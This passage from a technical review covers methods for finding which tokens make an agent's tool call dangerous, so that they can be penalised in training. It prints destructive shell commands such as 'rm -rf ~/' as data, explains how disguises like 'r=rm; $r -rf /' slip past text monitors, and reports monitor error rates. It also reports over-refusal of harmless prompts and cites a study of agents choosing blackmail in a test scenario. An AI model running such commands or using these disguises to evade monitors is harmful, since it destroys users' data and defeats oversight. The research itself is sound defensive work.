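Broken candidates like this also waste tests. *AutoDiDact* (Kumbhakern and Gopinath, 2026) gives an example in which a judge checks whether a short C program still crashes a compiler. Deleting arbitrary runs of characters took 111 tests, and 103 of the candidates did not compile. The judge could not distinguish these from valid programs that caused no crash. Deleting whole tokens took 58 tests. Also treating matching brackets as units took 47 tests and gave a shorter result. For tool calls, the units should be whole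 arguments, including their quotation marks.

### Monotonicity and noise

The usual reading of a ddmin result depends on monotonicity. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, define this to mean that if a set of tokens causes the failure, so does every larger set that contains it. Under this assumption, no token outside the result can be decisive by itself, because the tokens in the result cause the failure whatever happens to that token.

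Shell commands often violate monotonicity. Adding `echo` before `rm -rf ~/` makes it harmless, because the shell then only prints the text. Removing tokens can also make a safe command dangerous, which is worse for a localiser. The user may have asked for `rm -rf ~/old-repo/`, but if the tokeniser splits the path after the first slash, deleting `old-repo/` leaves a command that erases the home directory. A search that began with some other danger in the same call could end at this new one. The judge should therefore check for the original harm, such as the loss of a particular folder, rather than for danger in general.

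Even without monotonicity, ddmin's result is 1-minimal, because ddmin tests every single-token removal before it stops. Assuming monotonicity makes it possible to skip tests whose results the assumption predicts. Tao and Xue use earlier results to estimate how well the assumption holds, and skip tests with a matching probability. On programs that trigger software failures, this cut processing time by 59.2% compared with CHISEL, an existing tool.

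Even 1-minimality is guaranteed only if the judge is reliable. If the judge wrongly rates a candidate dangerous, ddmin deletes a token that the danger depends on and continues from a harmless command. If it wrongly rates one harmless, ddmin may keep a token it could have dropped. The first error is more serious because ddmin never restores deleted tokens.

Repeating each test and comparing the results helps if the errors are random, but it also multiplies the running time, as Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) point out in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. They work with simulated lifts and robots, where the same test can pass one time and fail the next. Their faster methods accept deletions provisionally, repeat tests only when necessary, and go back if a deletion turns out to be wrong. In their experiments, the reduced tests often reproduced the failure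 more reliably than the originals. However, repetition can't correct a monitor that makes the same mistake every time, as one with fixed rules does.

### Words that trigger refusals

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest use of ddmin on language models. It studies overrefusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. The system deletes parts of a refused prompt and checks whether the model still refuses what remains, but it never tests a deleted part by itself. It deletes whole sentences first, then words once only one sentence is left. In "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", it isolates "kill". Another model then rewrites only the isolated fragment, here as "terminate", and the original model no longer refuses.

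The search took an average of 14 calls per prompt across six models. For two collections of harmless prompts, the table shows the average share of initially refused prompts that the models answered after the rewrite.

| Prompts | Average length | Rewriting the fragment | Rewriting the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 8 words | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| OR-Bench | 18 words | 52.0% | 63.9% |

Changing only the fragment worked slightly better than changing everything on the short prompts, but almost half of the refusals remained on the longer ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to triggers outside the fragment, since ddmin returns one set of words sufficient to cause a refusal and a prompt can contain several. A targeted penalty based on a single search could likewise miss other dangerous tokens.

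The judge in these experiments was a small model that classified each response as a refusal or not. Three experts checked 400 of its verdicts. All 200 "not a refusal" verdicts were correct, but 6 of the 200 "refusal" verdicts were wrong. Errors of this kind make ddmin delete a word it should have kept.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on Aider, a command-line coding assistant. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless software requests, and rewriting the fragments fixed 121 of those refusals. This test is closer to an agent's work, but the method still edited the user's request rather than a tool call. A shell often can't run a command with missing tokens, even though a model can respond to a prompt with missing words.

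### Masking compared with attention

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares localisers directly. It introduces LLaDA-Guard, an 8-billion-parameter monitor for chat. The monitor is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. It hides some of a prompt's tokens and compares how well it can restore them under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe". The difference is the prompt's danger score.

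The researchers tested two ways of finding the tokens responsible for a high score. The first hides each token in turn, recomputes the score and records the drop. The second ranks tokens by their attention weights at the position of the verdict. These internal weights set how much each token contributes to the model's processing at a given position. Attention needs no extra runs, but as Lek and colleagues note, it shows which tokens the model weights heavily, not which ones change the score.

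In a test of the rankings, LLaDA-Guard replaced the top-ranked tokens of unsafe prompts with words that fit the label "safe". After each step, another monitor, Qwen3Guard, decided whether the prompt had become safe. Better rankings should need fewer edits. The table gives the percentage of prompts made safe within each number of edits, averaged over three collections of prompts. Among the twelve other monitors, all tested with attention, WildGuard had the highest percentage at five edits.

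| Localiser | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits | 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, masking | 37.6 | 47.9 | 53.3 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 48.9 | 52.1 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in how the tokens were ranked. Masking led by 16.3 points after one edit, which is the most relevant figure for a penalty on very few tokens. Its lead after five edits is less certain, because its results for the three collections (99.0%, 55.0% and 17.0%) average 57.0%, not 60.7%. Using 57.0% reduces the lead from 7.7 points to 4.0.

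The experiment used prompts, not tool calls, and no one executed anything. A prompt also counts as repaired even if its meaning has changed. For example, a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. Still, the result supports measuring each token's effect over reading it from attention. Masking also means the developer doesn't need to choose replacements. But it works only with a monitor trained on texts with gaps, and a sandbox can't run a command with masked tokens.

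### Choosing the replacements

Random replacements give misleading results. Replacing any token of the December command with a lone quotation mark leaves a string unfinished, so the shell deletes nothing and `plan/` appears as decisive as `~/`. Other replacements leave the command valid but still mislead. Replacing `plan/` with `#` turns the rest of the line into a comment, so the home directory isn't deleted and `plan/` looks responsible.

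Drawing alternatives from the policy avoids most malformed calls, and it also helps to replace a path with another path and a command with another command. A parser can catch the rest, which the developer should drop from the calculation instead of counting as harmless. Hildebrandt and Zeller's definition of a test allows for this with a third result, "unresolved", besides pass and fail.

Equivalent tokens cause the opposite problem. Replacing `~/` with `$HOME` or `/Users/anna/` leaves the danger unchanged, which lowers the average drop for `~/`, as in the first table. Grouping `~/` with its equivalents and trying only replacements from outside the group fixes this. Software can group paths by expanding each one to its full form, if it runs on a machine with the same home directory as the user's.

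The same group is useful in training. To keep probability from moving to `$HOME`, an unlikelihood loss can cover the whole group $E$:

$$-\log\Big(1 - \sum_{v \in E} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Substitution produces the list with no extra work, because the replacements that leave the score high are the ones to add. Longer spellings are harder to include. For example, `/Users/anna/` begins with a slash, as many harmless paths do, so its first token can't simply be added to the group.

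### Replacing meanings instead of tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that tokens are the wrong thing to reason about, because a token's meaning depends on its context. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then ask what the same agent would do if it met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Earlier methods reason about the token, so they make "2" more likely in the jungle and predict that the agent will face the lion, even though it hid from the bear.

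Their method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as cautious or brave. It infers from the first scene that the agent tends to be cautious, predicts the meaning of its action in the second, and then converts that meaning back into an action. For action $a$, meaning $m$ and context $x$, the last step is Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid m, x) = \frac{P(m \mid a, x)\,P(a \mid x)}{P(m \mid x)}$$

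In effect, it keeps the actions the agent might plausibly take and favours those with the right meaning.

In one test, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL, an older model, to write about women instead of men, and asked how each biography would have read after the change. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-level one. In a test with emotions in Reddit comments, the figures were 2% and 32%. These gaps are partly expected, because their method conditions on the property that the test measures. The gaps were still large when a language model chose the categories, at 12% and 38% for the biographies and 27% and 54% for the comments.

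Pona and colleagues change the context while keeping the action's meaning, whereas a localiser changes part of the action and keeps the context, but the same reasoning applies to both. For the December command, it is useful to ask what happens if the target is inside the repository instead of outside it. It makes no difference whether the new token is `build/` or `dist/`. Under the formula, the replacements are therefore the arguments the policy might write that lie inside the repository.

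The main drawbacks, according to Pona and colleagues, are the number of samples required and the need to define the categories. Categories are easier to define for tool calls than for biographies, because a path is either inside the repository or outside it, and an email recipient is either in the company or not. A training loss still applies to tokens, so when changing an argument's meaning removes the danger, the simplest choice is to give every token in that argument the same weight, as with the parsed arguments in the previous section.

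### What monitors and simulators miss

The monitor's mistakes carry over to the localiser. If the monitor flags every `rm -rf` as dangerous, the localiser will point to `rm` and `-rf` whatever the target is. Yang's test set helps to check for this because it includes near-identical pairs, such as `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which a monitor should allow, and `rm -rf /`, which it should block. The table shows error rates on 300 such scenarios. A false alarm is a safe action that the monitor did not allow outright, and a miss is an action it should have blocked but let through, with or without a warning.

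| Monitor | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 0.0% | 88.4% |
| AgentTrust, 170 rules | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2% | 0.0% |

NeMo Guardrails is a framework for moderating chat, and its false alarms show how badly a chat monitor can do on commands. AgentTrust's own results are probably optimistic, because Yang wrote both the rules and the labels. On 630 further scenarios, the rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions, but Yang had already added rules for cases the earlier ones had failed on.

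AgentTrust's rules gave the right yes-or-no verdict in 95.0% of the 300 scenarios but chose the right one of five risk levels in only 73.7%. A localiser should therefore count only drops in the risk score that change the verdict.

A text monitor can miss a command whose text disguises what it does. `r=rm; $r -rf /` hides the name `rm` in a variable, and an alias can rename it to anything. AgentTrust rewrites the text to undo nine kinds of disguise before applying its rules. Without this step, its miss rate on the 630 scenarios rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Rewriting can't supply a variable or alias that an earlier command defined, or reveal what a file contains. Yang gives the example of an upload command that is harmless or catastrophic depending on the data it sends.

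A sandbox expands variables and aliases as the real shell would and reads the actual contents of scripts, but it contains only the files and settings that someone copied into it. In a new sandbox, the home directory is almost empty, so `rm -rf ~/` destroys nothing of value. The developer needs to add realistic files, compare them before and after each run, and restore them before the next. A sandbox also does not show which effects are harmful. Yang notes that an agent can leak a customer database through a network connection that the sandbox permits.

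A model-based simulator uses a language model to make up the result of the call. ToolEmu, one of the systems Yang describes, works this way. It needs no copied files, which is convenient for tools such as email and payments, but its predictions depend on guesses about the machine. In the incident with the family photos, the agent treated a folder as empty, and a simulator with the same information could easily do the same. Yang's comparison does not include simulators, so the error rates above don't apply to them. For physical systems, Valle and colleagues cite a study of driving simulators in which repeated runs of the same test often disagreed. In some set-ups, the more severe form of this problem affected up to 74% of tests. Those simulators compute physics, so the figure doesn't transfer to tool calls, but it is a reason to run any simulator more than once before relying on it.

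### Errors in both directions

False alarms and misses affect the two search methods differently. Suppose a call has 30 tokens, 27 of them irrelevant, and the developer marks a token if any of 8 replacements appears to remove the danger. Replacing an irrelevant token leaves the call dangerous, so a single miss by the judge marks that token wrongly. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 5.4% would give each irrelevant token a 36% chance of being marked, or about 10 wrong marks per call. A rate of 0.8% would give fewer than 2. False alarms matter less, because a decisive token usually has several harmless replacements, and the judge would have to flag all of them as dangerous for the token to go unmarked.

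False alarms do more damage with ddmin. In the search on the December command, 12 of the 14 candidates were harmless, and a false alarm on any of them could misdirect the search. At AgentTrust's false-alarm rate of 2.3%, at least one would occur in 24% of such searches. Adding DeepSeek-V3 raises the rate to 9.0% and the chance to 68%. The combined monitor is therefore better for replacing tokens one at a time, and the rules alone are better for ddmin.

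These figures are rough. A monitor that misjudges one version of a command will probably misjudge similar ones, so its errors are not independent. A practical solution is to search with a monitor that uses little compute, then run in a sandbox the few replacements that seemed to remove the danger. This check matters most when those replacements become chosen outputs in DPO, because a monitor could miss a disguised deletion such as `r=rm; $r -rf ~/`.

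## Replacing a token and letting the model continue

Substitution leaves the later tokens of a call in place, even if the model would never have written them after the new one. To avoid this, the developer can use rollouts, which means cutting the call after some token, letting the model write the rest many times, and having a monitor or simulator judge each finished version.

Write $q(y_{\le t})$ for the risk after token $t$, meaning the probability that the policy goes on to complete a dangerous action. If $h$ of $N$ rollouts are dangerous, the estimate is $h/N$. The jump at a token is the change in risk when the model adds it:

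$$J_t = q(y_{\le t}) - q(y_{<t})$$

The table shows invented risks for the December command. Before the first token, the risk is 0.009.

| Token added | Risk afterwards | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| `-rf` | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| `tests/` | 0.011 | 0 |
| `patches/` | 0.011 | 0 |
| `plan/` | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| `~/` | 0.900 | 0.888 |
| End of call | 1.000 | 0.100 |

Replacing `rm`, `-rf` or `~/` lowered the monitor's score by the same amount, and by more than replacing any other token. Rollouts distinguish the three because the agent writes `rm -rf` in almost every clean-up and nearly always finishes safely. The risk after `~/` is below 1 because the model could still add `old-repo/` and delete only that folder.

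Before the model picks a token, the risk is the average over all the tokens it might pick, weighted by their probabilities. If the token it picks has probability $p$, and the alternatives lead to an average risk of $r$, then

$$J_t = (1-p)\,\big[q(y_{\le t}) - r\big]$$

A jump can therefore never exceed $1-p$, so it understates the effect of habitual mistakes, as the probability-weighted substitution score does. For these mistakes, the developer should forbid the token, sample continuations from the alternatives, and use the difference in brackets instead of the jump.

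### Critical tokens in mathematics

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, measured the chance of success after each token in wrong answers to mathematics problems. They took 100 wrong answers from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 100 from the harder MATH set, all written by the open model Llama-3-8B. They sampled 64 rollouts from every token and defined the critical token as the first one that meets two conditions:

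- None of its 64 rollouts reaches the correct answer.
- After every later token, fewer than 5% of rollouts do.

They found such a token in all 100 MATH answers and 99 of the GSM8K answers. Some token will nearly always qualify, because a wrong answer has no chance of success once the model has finished it, so the effect of replacing the token is more informative. When they forbade the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts were correct, and over 90% of the problems had at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. In one example, the model never reached the right answer after "owed" but often did after "paid".

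With the critical token in place, both figures are zero by definition. But 64 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence, so the model may still occasionally succeed after the critical token.

In 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers, the critical token differed from the one that human annotators had marked as the error.

| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
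|---|---|---|
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Before it | 33 | 56 |
| After it | 32 | 31 |

A model can commit to a bad approach before it writes anything false. The word "owed" is not an error, but it starts a sentence that leads to the wrong calculation. A model can also write a wrong number and still have some chance of correcting it, until it uses that number in a later step.

### Which token to penalise

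For tool calls, the point of no return is a poor target. After writing `~/` in the December command, the agent could still have avoided the harm, so a strict version of the rule would select the end-of-call token. Penalising that token could leave calls unclosed, as in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiment. The visible error, `~/`, is a better target here, but an annotator has to find it. The largest jump falls on the same token, and rollouts can find it without an annotator.

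Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, compared the two targets in mathematics. They define a cliff token as one where the estimated success probability falls from $\hat p_{t-1}$ to $\hat p_t$ by more than a fixed amount plus a margin for noise:

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

With 64 rollouts, the drop must be at least 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the two probabilities. The team then cut wrong answers just before the first cliff token or just before the critical token and let the model continue. Cutting before the cliff produced more correct answers in 18 of 19 combinations of model and test. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a test similar to GSM8K, the success rate was 43% when cutting before the cliff and 12% when cutting before the critical token. Part of this gap follows from the definitions,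 because a cliff always comes after a prefix with a fair chance of success. The gap still supports penalising the trigger rather than the point of no return.

Of the answers with at least one cliff, 32.4% were still correct. In one of these, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to check its arithmetic. An agent can reconsider in the same way while it is reasoning, but it has little opportunity to do so once it is writing a shell command.

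Some cliffs are probably not real. In 9–48% of them, depending on the model, the model had given the token a probability above 99%. Such a token can change the success probability by at most $1-p$, which is less than one percentage point, so a measured drop of 18 points or more is almost certainly noise. The margin reduces false alarms, but where the true success probability is 50%, one would still occur about every 360 tokens.

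The training results fit this explanation. Ko and colleagues used DPO on pairs of single tokens, with the cliff token as the rejected output. Training on pairs from near-certain cliffs improved accuracy less than training on the others. It changed the probability of near-certain cliff tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, while the probability of less certain ones fell by up to 5 points. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the model's strong initial preference for the near-certain tokens, which may also play a part. Before penalising a token, a developer should repeat the measurement at that token with new rollouts.

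### Pivotal token search

Sampling from every token is wasteful if only one or two matter. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model with a faster method, pivotal token search, which Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) describe in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the success probability before and after a segment, starting with the whole answer.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, drop the segment.
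3. If they differ by at least the threshold and the segment is a single token, keep that token as pivotal.
4. Otherwise, split the segment in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

The search splits the tokens where the log-probabilities on each side add up to about half the total. In the December command, `~/` is so improbable that it accounts for most of the total, so the first split separates it from the five tokens before it. With a threshold of 0.2, the value in the report's illustration, the search drops those five tokens together because the risk rises only from 0.009 to 0.012. It then splits the rest, keeps `~/` and drops the end of the call. This requires rollouts from three prefixes, compared with seven for a full scan.

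The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel out within a segment. Abdin and colleagues say that it finds every pivotal token only if the success probability moves in nearly one direction. Ko and colleagues tested a shortcut that compares the two ends of fixed blocks. It found 41% of the cliffs with blocks of 4 tokens and 34% with blocks of 32. Some of the missed cliffs may have been noise at a single position, which would disappear by the end of the block. The risk probably changes direction less often within a short tool call than in a long proof.

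Each pivotal token yields a preference pair. The prompt is the question plus everything up to that token, the chosen output is one token that raises the success probability, and the rejected output is one that lowers it. For the December command, the prompt would end with `plan/`, the chosen token would end the call, and the rejected token would be `~/`. DPO then compares two tokens in the same context and leaves `rm`, `-rf` and the project folders out of the loss, so it needs no mask.

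One round of DPO, mostly on such pairs, raised Phi-4's score on a mathematics test from 77.1% to 80.5% and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 47.3% to 53.6%. Its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 63.0%.

Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, "cross-multiplying" and "multiplying both sides by" were both valid, but the search selected the first because the model succeeded more often with it. Penalizing tokens found this way could similarly discourage an agent from using a legitimate command that it tends to handle badly.

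Safety played a small role in this training. Only 3,000 of the 250,297 pairs (1.2%) were in the category "unknown + safety", which also seems to cover questions the model can't answer. The team used the search where it could check answers automatically, as in mathematics and coding, so the search may not have produced the safety pairs. The team also kept only questions that the model answered correctly 20–80% of the time. That filter would exclude most dangerous tool calls. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder in 1% of clean-ups has a 99% success rate, which is above the 80% limit.

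### Forks at unexpected tokens

A jump compares a token with the average alternative, but a developer building a preference pair needs to know which alternatives are safe. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues measured each alternative separately in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each position in an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers.

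In a question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin" and a wrong answer became the most likely. At least one sudden change occurred in 27% of answers on GSM8K, 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names, and none on a coin-flip task. Some changes occurred at tokens that look irrelevant, such as an opening bracket.

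Shell commands have forks like this too. `rm -rf ~/old-repo/` deletes one folder, but with a space after the first slash it deletes the whole home directory. A search that starts from a safe call needs a cut-off lower than 5%, or it will skip `~/`, which has a probability of 1% in the running example.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples whole sentences of reasoning. It compares 100 rollouts that keep a sentence with 100 that replace it, and counts only replacements with a different meaning. For tool calls, grouping `~/` with `$HOME` likewise excludes replacements that don't change the meaning.

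*Thought Branches* (2025) applies resampling to an agent's decision about whether to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail, sampled 100 rollouts per sentence, and had a language model judge the outcomes. The experiment resamples sentences of reasoning rather than tokens in a call, but it shows that developers can use the method where no answer key exists.

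### Testing the tokens of correct answers

The same test can show which tokens a good output depends on. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) start from answers the model got right. They replace each token with the model's second and third choices and let the model finish the answer greedily, always taking the most probable next token. A token is critical if both replacements lead to a wrong answer.

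Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens met this condition, and for Qwen2.5-7B over 80% of them were numbers. The team then fine-tuned the models on only the critical tokens. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% on eleven mathematics tests, compared with 52.8% after fine-tuning on all tokens and 55.4% with an equal share of tokens chosen because the model was uncertain about them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over fine-tuning on all tokens was only 0.5 points.

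The test would probably mark `old-repo/` in a safe call such as `rm -rf ~/old-repo/`. Training could then reinforce that token while a separate penalty lowers the probability of stopping after `~/`. But a single greedy continuation shows only one likely outcome, so this version of the test can't detect harm that follows a token one time in ten.

### The cost of rollouts

Ko and colleagues calculate that generating $N$ rollouts from every position of a $T$-token answer takes about $NT^2/2$ tokens. Lin and colleagues' experiment used an average of 581,425 extra tokens per GSM8K answer and 7,613,942 per MATH answer. At 64 rollouts per position, the formula implies answers of about 135 and 490 tokens. Lin and colleagues decided this took too much compute for large training sets and switched to an estimate based on two models' likelihoods, which takes less compute and is covered in the next section.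 Bigelow and colleagues' branching method used about a million tokens per answer.

Tool calls need less compute because they are short. At 64 rollouts per position, a 30-token call needs about 28,000 extra tokens and 1,920 judgements. The judgements would take about 3 seconds with a rule-based monitor and 43 minutes with DeepSeek-V3 if run one after another at the speeds Yang measured. If the harm appears only several steps after the call, each rollout must include those steps, and the compute needed rises accordingly.

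Running the positions in parallel saves time but not tokens. Ruan and colleagues process all positions of an answer in one batch, which reduced the time for 1,000 answers from 13.29 to 0.50 hours for Qwen2.5-7B. *Forking Fast* (2026) tries to reduce the number of samples instead. It assumes that the outcome probabilities stay nearly flat between sudden changes, so neighbouring positions can help distinguish a real change from noise. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) examines whether the model's internal activations already encode how often each candidate token leads to success. If they do, a simple probe could replace some rollouts.

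Small samples also make the choice of tokens unstable. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) studied the common shortcut of giving the model the prefix as new text instead of resuming from its saved internal state. The shortcut introduces rounding differences that slightly change the model's probabilities. Matteson measured the effect of swapping tokens where the model's top two choices were close, using four rollouts for each choice. With re-fed text, 33.8% of the estimates changed sign or moved to or from zero. Even an exact repeat from the saved state changed 15.1% of them.

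These errors mostly cancel in averages, but a localiser has to pick individual tokens. When one of two runs used re-fed text, 68% of the tokens selected in either run were selected in both. When both runs used the saved state, 84% were. With 16 rollouts per choice, the figures were 90% and 96%. Software that makes rounding independent of how requests are grouped removed all the disagreement, so it is worth using where possible.

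### When harm is rare

Rollouts can't measure a risk they never encounter. If harm follows a prefix with probability $q$, the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

| Harm follows | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 29 |
| 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 |

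If the risk of harm is 1 in 1,000, 64 rollouts have a 6% chance of showing any harm. Comparing two small risks takes far more samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a token doubles the risk from 1 to 2 in 1,000, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer needs about 18,500 rollouts from before the token and another 18,500 from after it.

The judge's errors make this harder. Among 3,000 rollouts with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, about 3 would be harmful. A judge with AgentTrust's 2.3% false-alarm rate would also flag about 69 harmless ones. Sampling more rollouts does not correct this, so a sandbox or a person has to check the flagged cases.

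Rarity matters less once the developer has a dangerous call to study. Finding one by sampling from the start may take thousands of attempts. Once the developer has one, the jumps in its probability must add up to nearly 1, and if a single token accounts for most of that total, 64 rollouts per position are more than enough to detect it. In the December example, they would easily detect the rise from 0.012 to 0.900.

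This shortcut fails when the risk is still small after the call is complete. For example, an agent that skips a backup may cause a permanent loss only one time in 1,000, when something else goes wrong later. Every jump in risk within that call is tiny, so the full sample sizes are still needed.

### Starting from someone else's prefix

Rare harm shows up sooner when we sample from a model that causes it more often and then correct for the difference. The correction weights each harmful rollout by the policy's probability of writing it divided by the other model's probability. Suppose the policy writes `~/` one time in 1,000 and a deliberately careless model writes it half the time, with everything else equal. Five samples from the careless model then give a better than 95% chance of seeing the harm, and each harmful sample has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The correction becomes unreliable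 for long continuations because it multiplies the ratios for every token, so a few samples can dominate the result.

A developer can also start from a dangerous prefix written by a tester, another model or the user who reported an incident. Harm may follow in most rollouts when the policy continues from there, but this measures only the risk *given* that prefix. To find how much the prefix contributes to the agent's overall risk, the developer must multiply this risk by the probability that the policy would write the prefix. If the agent would produce it once in a million calls, penalising its tokens will prevent very little harm, even if every continuation is dangerous.

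The estimates also depend on the policy that generated the continuations. After `~/`, one agent might nearly always end the call, while another might usually add `old-repo/`. The same token would then have a large jump for the first agent and a small one for the second.

Ruan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that critical-token labels transfer imperfectly between models. They trained two related models on correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B, using the critical tokens found for that model. This worked better than training on every token of the same answers, but worse than using each model's own answers and labels. The second comparison changed both the answers and the labels, so we can't tell how much of the drop in performance came from the labels.

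Training creates the same problem for a single agent, because each update changes the policy. If a penalty on `~/` shifts probability to `$HOME`, the risk after `plan/` may be as high as before. New rollouts from that point would show this, but a developer who reused the old ones would keep penalising a token the agent no longer writes.

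## Comparing likelihoods under a safe and an unsafe model

Rollouts show what can happen after a token, but analyzing a single call can require generating tens of thousands of extra tokens. A contrastive estimate needs only two probabilities per token. The developer trains one copy of the model on good outputs and another on bad ones, runs both over the dangerous call, and marks the tokens that are much more probable under the bad copy. Both copies only score text, so the bad one doesn't need access to tools.

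### What the ratio measures

Write $P^+$ for a token's probability under the good model and $P^-$ for its probability under the bad one. The simplest comparison is the ratio $P^-/P^+$. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, explain when such a ratio is informative. Suppose $P^-$ is the policy's own next-token distribution among outputs that end in danger, and $P^+$ is the same among outputs that end safely. Nguyen and colleagues state the result for success at a task. With danger in its place, Bayes' rule gives

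$$\log \frac{P^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \text{logit}\, q(y_{\le t}) - \text{logit}\, q(y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the risk that rollouts estimate and $\text{logit}\, q = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is its log-odds. The log-ratio is therefore another way of measuring the jump in risk.

In the December example, the risk rises from 0.012 to 0.900 when the model adds `~/`. Among calls that begin with the same five tokens, 75% of the dangerous ones continue with `~/`, compared with 0.1% of the safe ones. The ratio is about 740 for `~/` and 1.1 for `rm`. Comparing likelihoods under two models that matched these distributions would identify `~/` as the dangerous argument without any rollouts.

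The ratio also makes errors that the jump does not. When the model ends the call after `~/`, the risk rises only from 0.900 to 1, but the log-odds become infinite because no safe call ends there. Without a cap, the end-of-call token would rank above `~/`. Mistakes that the policy makes habitually remain hard to detect. If the policy wrote `~/` 95% of the time and every alternative were safe, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

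The identity holds only if both distributions come from one policy, split by outcome. Nguyen and colleagues point out that texts labelled "helpful" and "unhelpful" may also differ in length, formatting or the values they reveal, in which case the ratio reflects those differences too.

### The cDPO score

In their method, cDPO, Lin and colleagues score each token of a wrong answer as follows:

$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \beta \log P^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log Z$$

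Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the contrast and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. $Z$ makes the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1. A low score is supposed to mark a critical token, so the loss gives each token of the rejected answer a weight of $1-s_t$:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\gamma \sum_t c_t(y^+) - \gamma \sum_t (1-s_t)\, c_t(y^-)\Big)$$

with $\gamma$ in the role that $\beta$ has in DPO. Lin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, which makes the score before normalisation $(P^+)^2/P^-$. The table works this out for three invented tokens.

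| Token | $P^+$ | $P^-$ | cDPO score | cDPO weight | Ratio $P^-/P^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of bad outputs | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 12 |
| Rare in both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Common in both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |

The second token is merely rare, but cDPO penalises it almost as heavily as the first. If an agent deletes a project folder with an unusual name, that name could receive nearly the same weight as `~/`. The pure ratio avoids this problem because it is 1 whenever both models give a token the same probability.

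The problem comes from an extra term in the score. Before normalisation, $\log s_t$ equals $\log P^+ + \beta \log (P^+/P^-)$, which is the scaled log-ratio plus the token's log-probability under the good model. Including that log-probability makes sense when choosing the next token, as in the related technique of contrastive decoding, but not when assigning blame. Normalisation doesn't remove it. Where the two models agree on the whole distribution, $Z$ is 1 and the score stays at 0.05. Where they disagree, $Z$ is greater than 1, which lowers every score and raises every weight.

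cDPO would still do well on the December command, because its routine tokens are common. If both models gave them the probabilities assumed earlier, their weights would be 0.1 or 0.2, and their share of DPO's push would fall from 45% to about 12%.

### Results in mathematics

To build the two models, Lin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training problem and checked the final results. The good model learned from one random correct answer per problem. The bad model learned from one answer for each of the most common wrong results, with enough results included to account for half of the wrong answers. For example, if three of ten wrong answers gave one result, two gave another and the rest were all different, it learned from one answer with each of the first two results.

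The table shows the average accuracy of three models: Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and DeepSeekMath 7B. RPO adds a term to DPO that keeps the chosen answer probable.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 70.1% | 30.9% |
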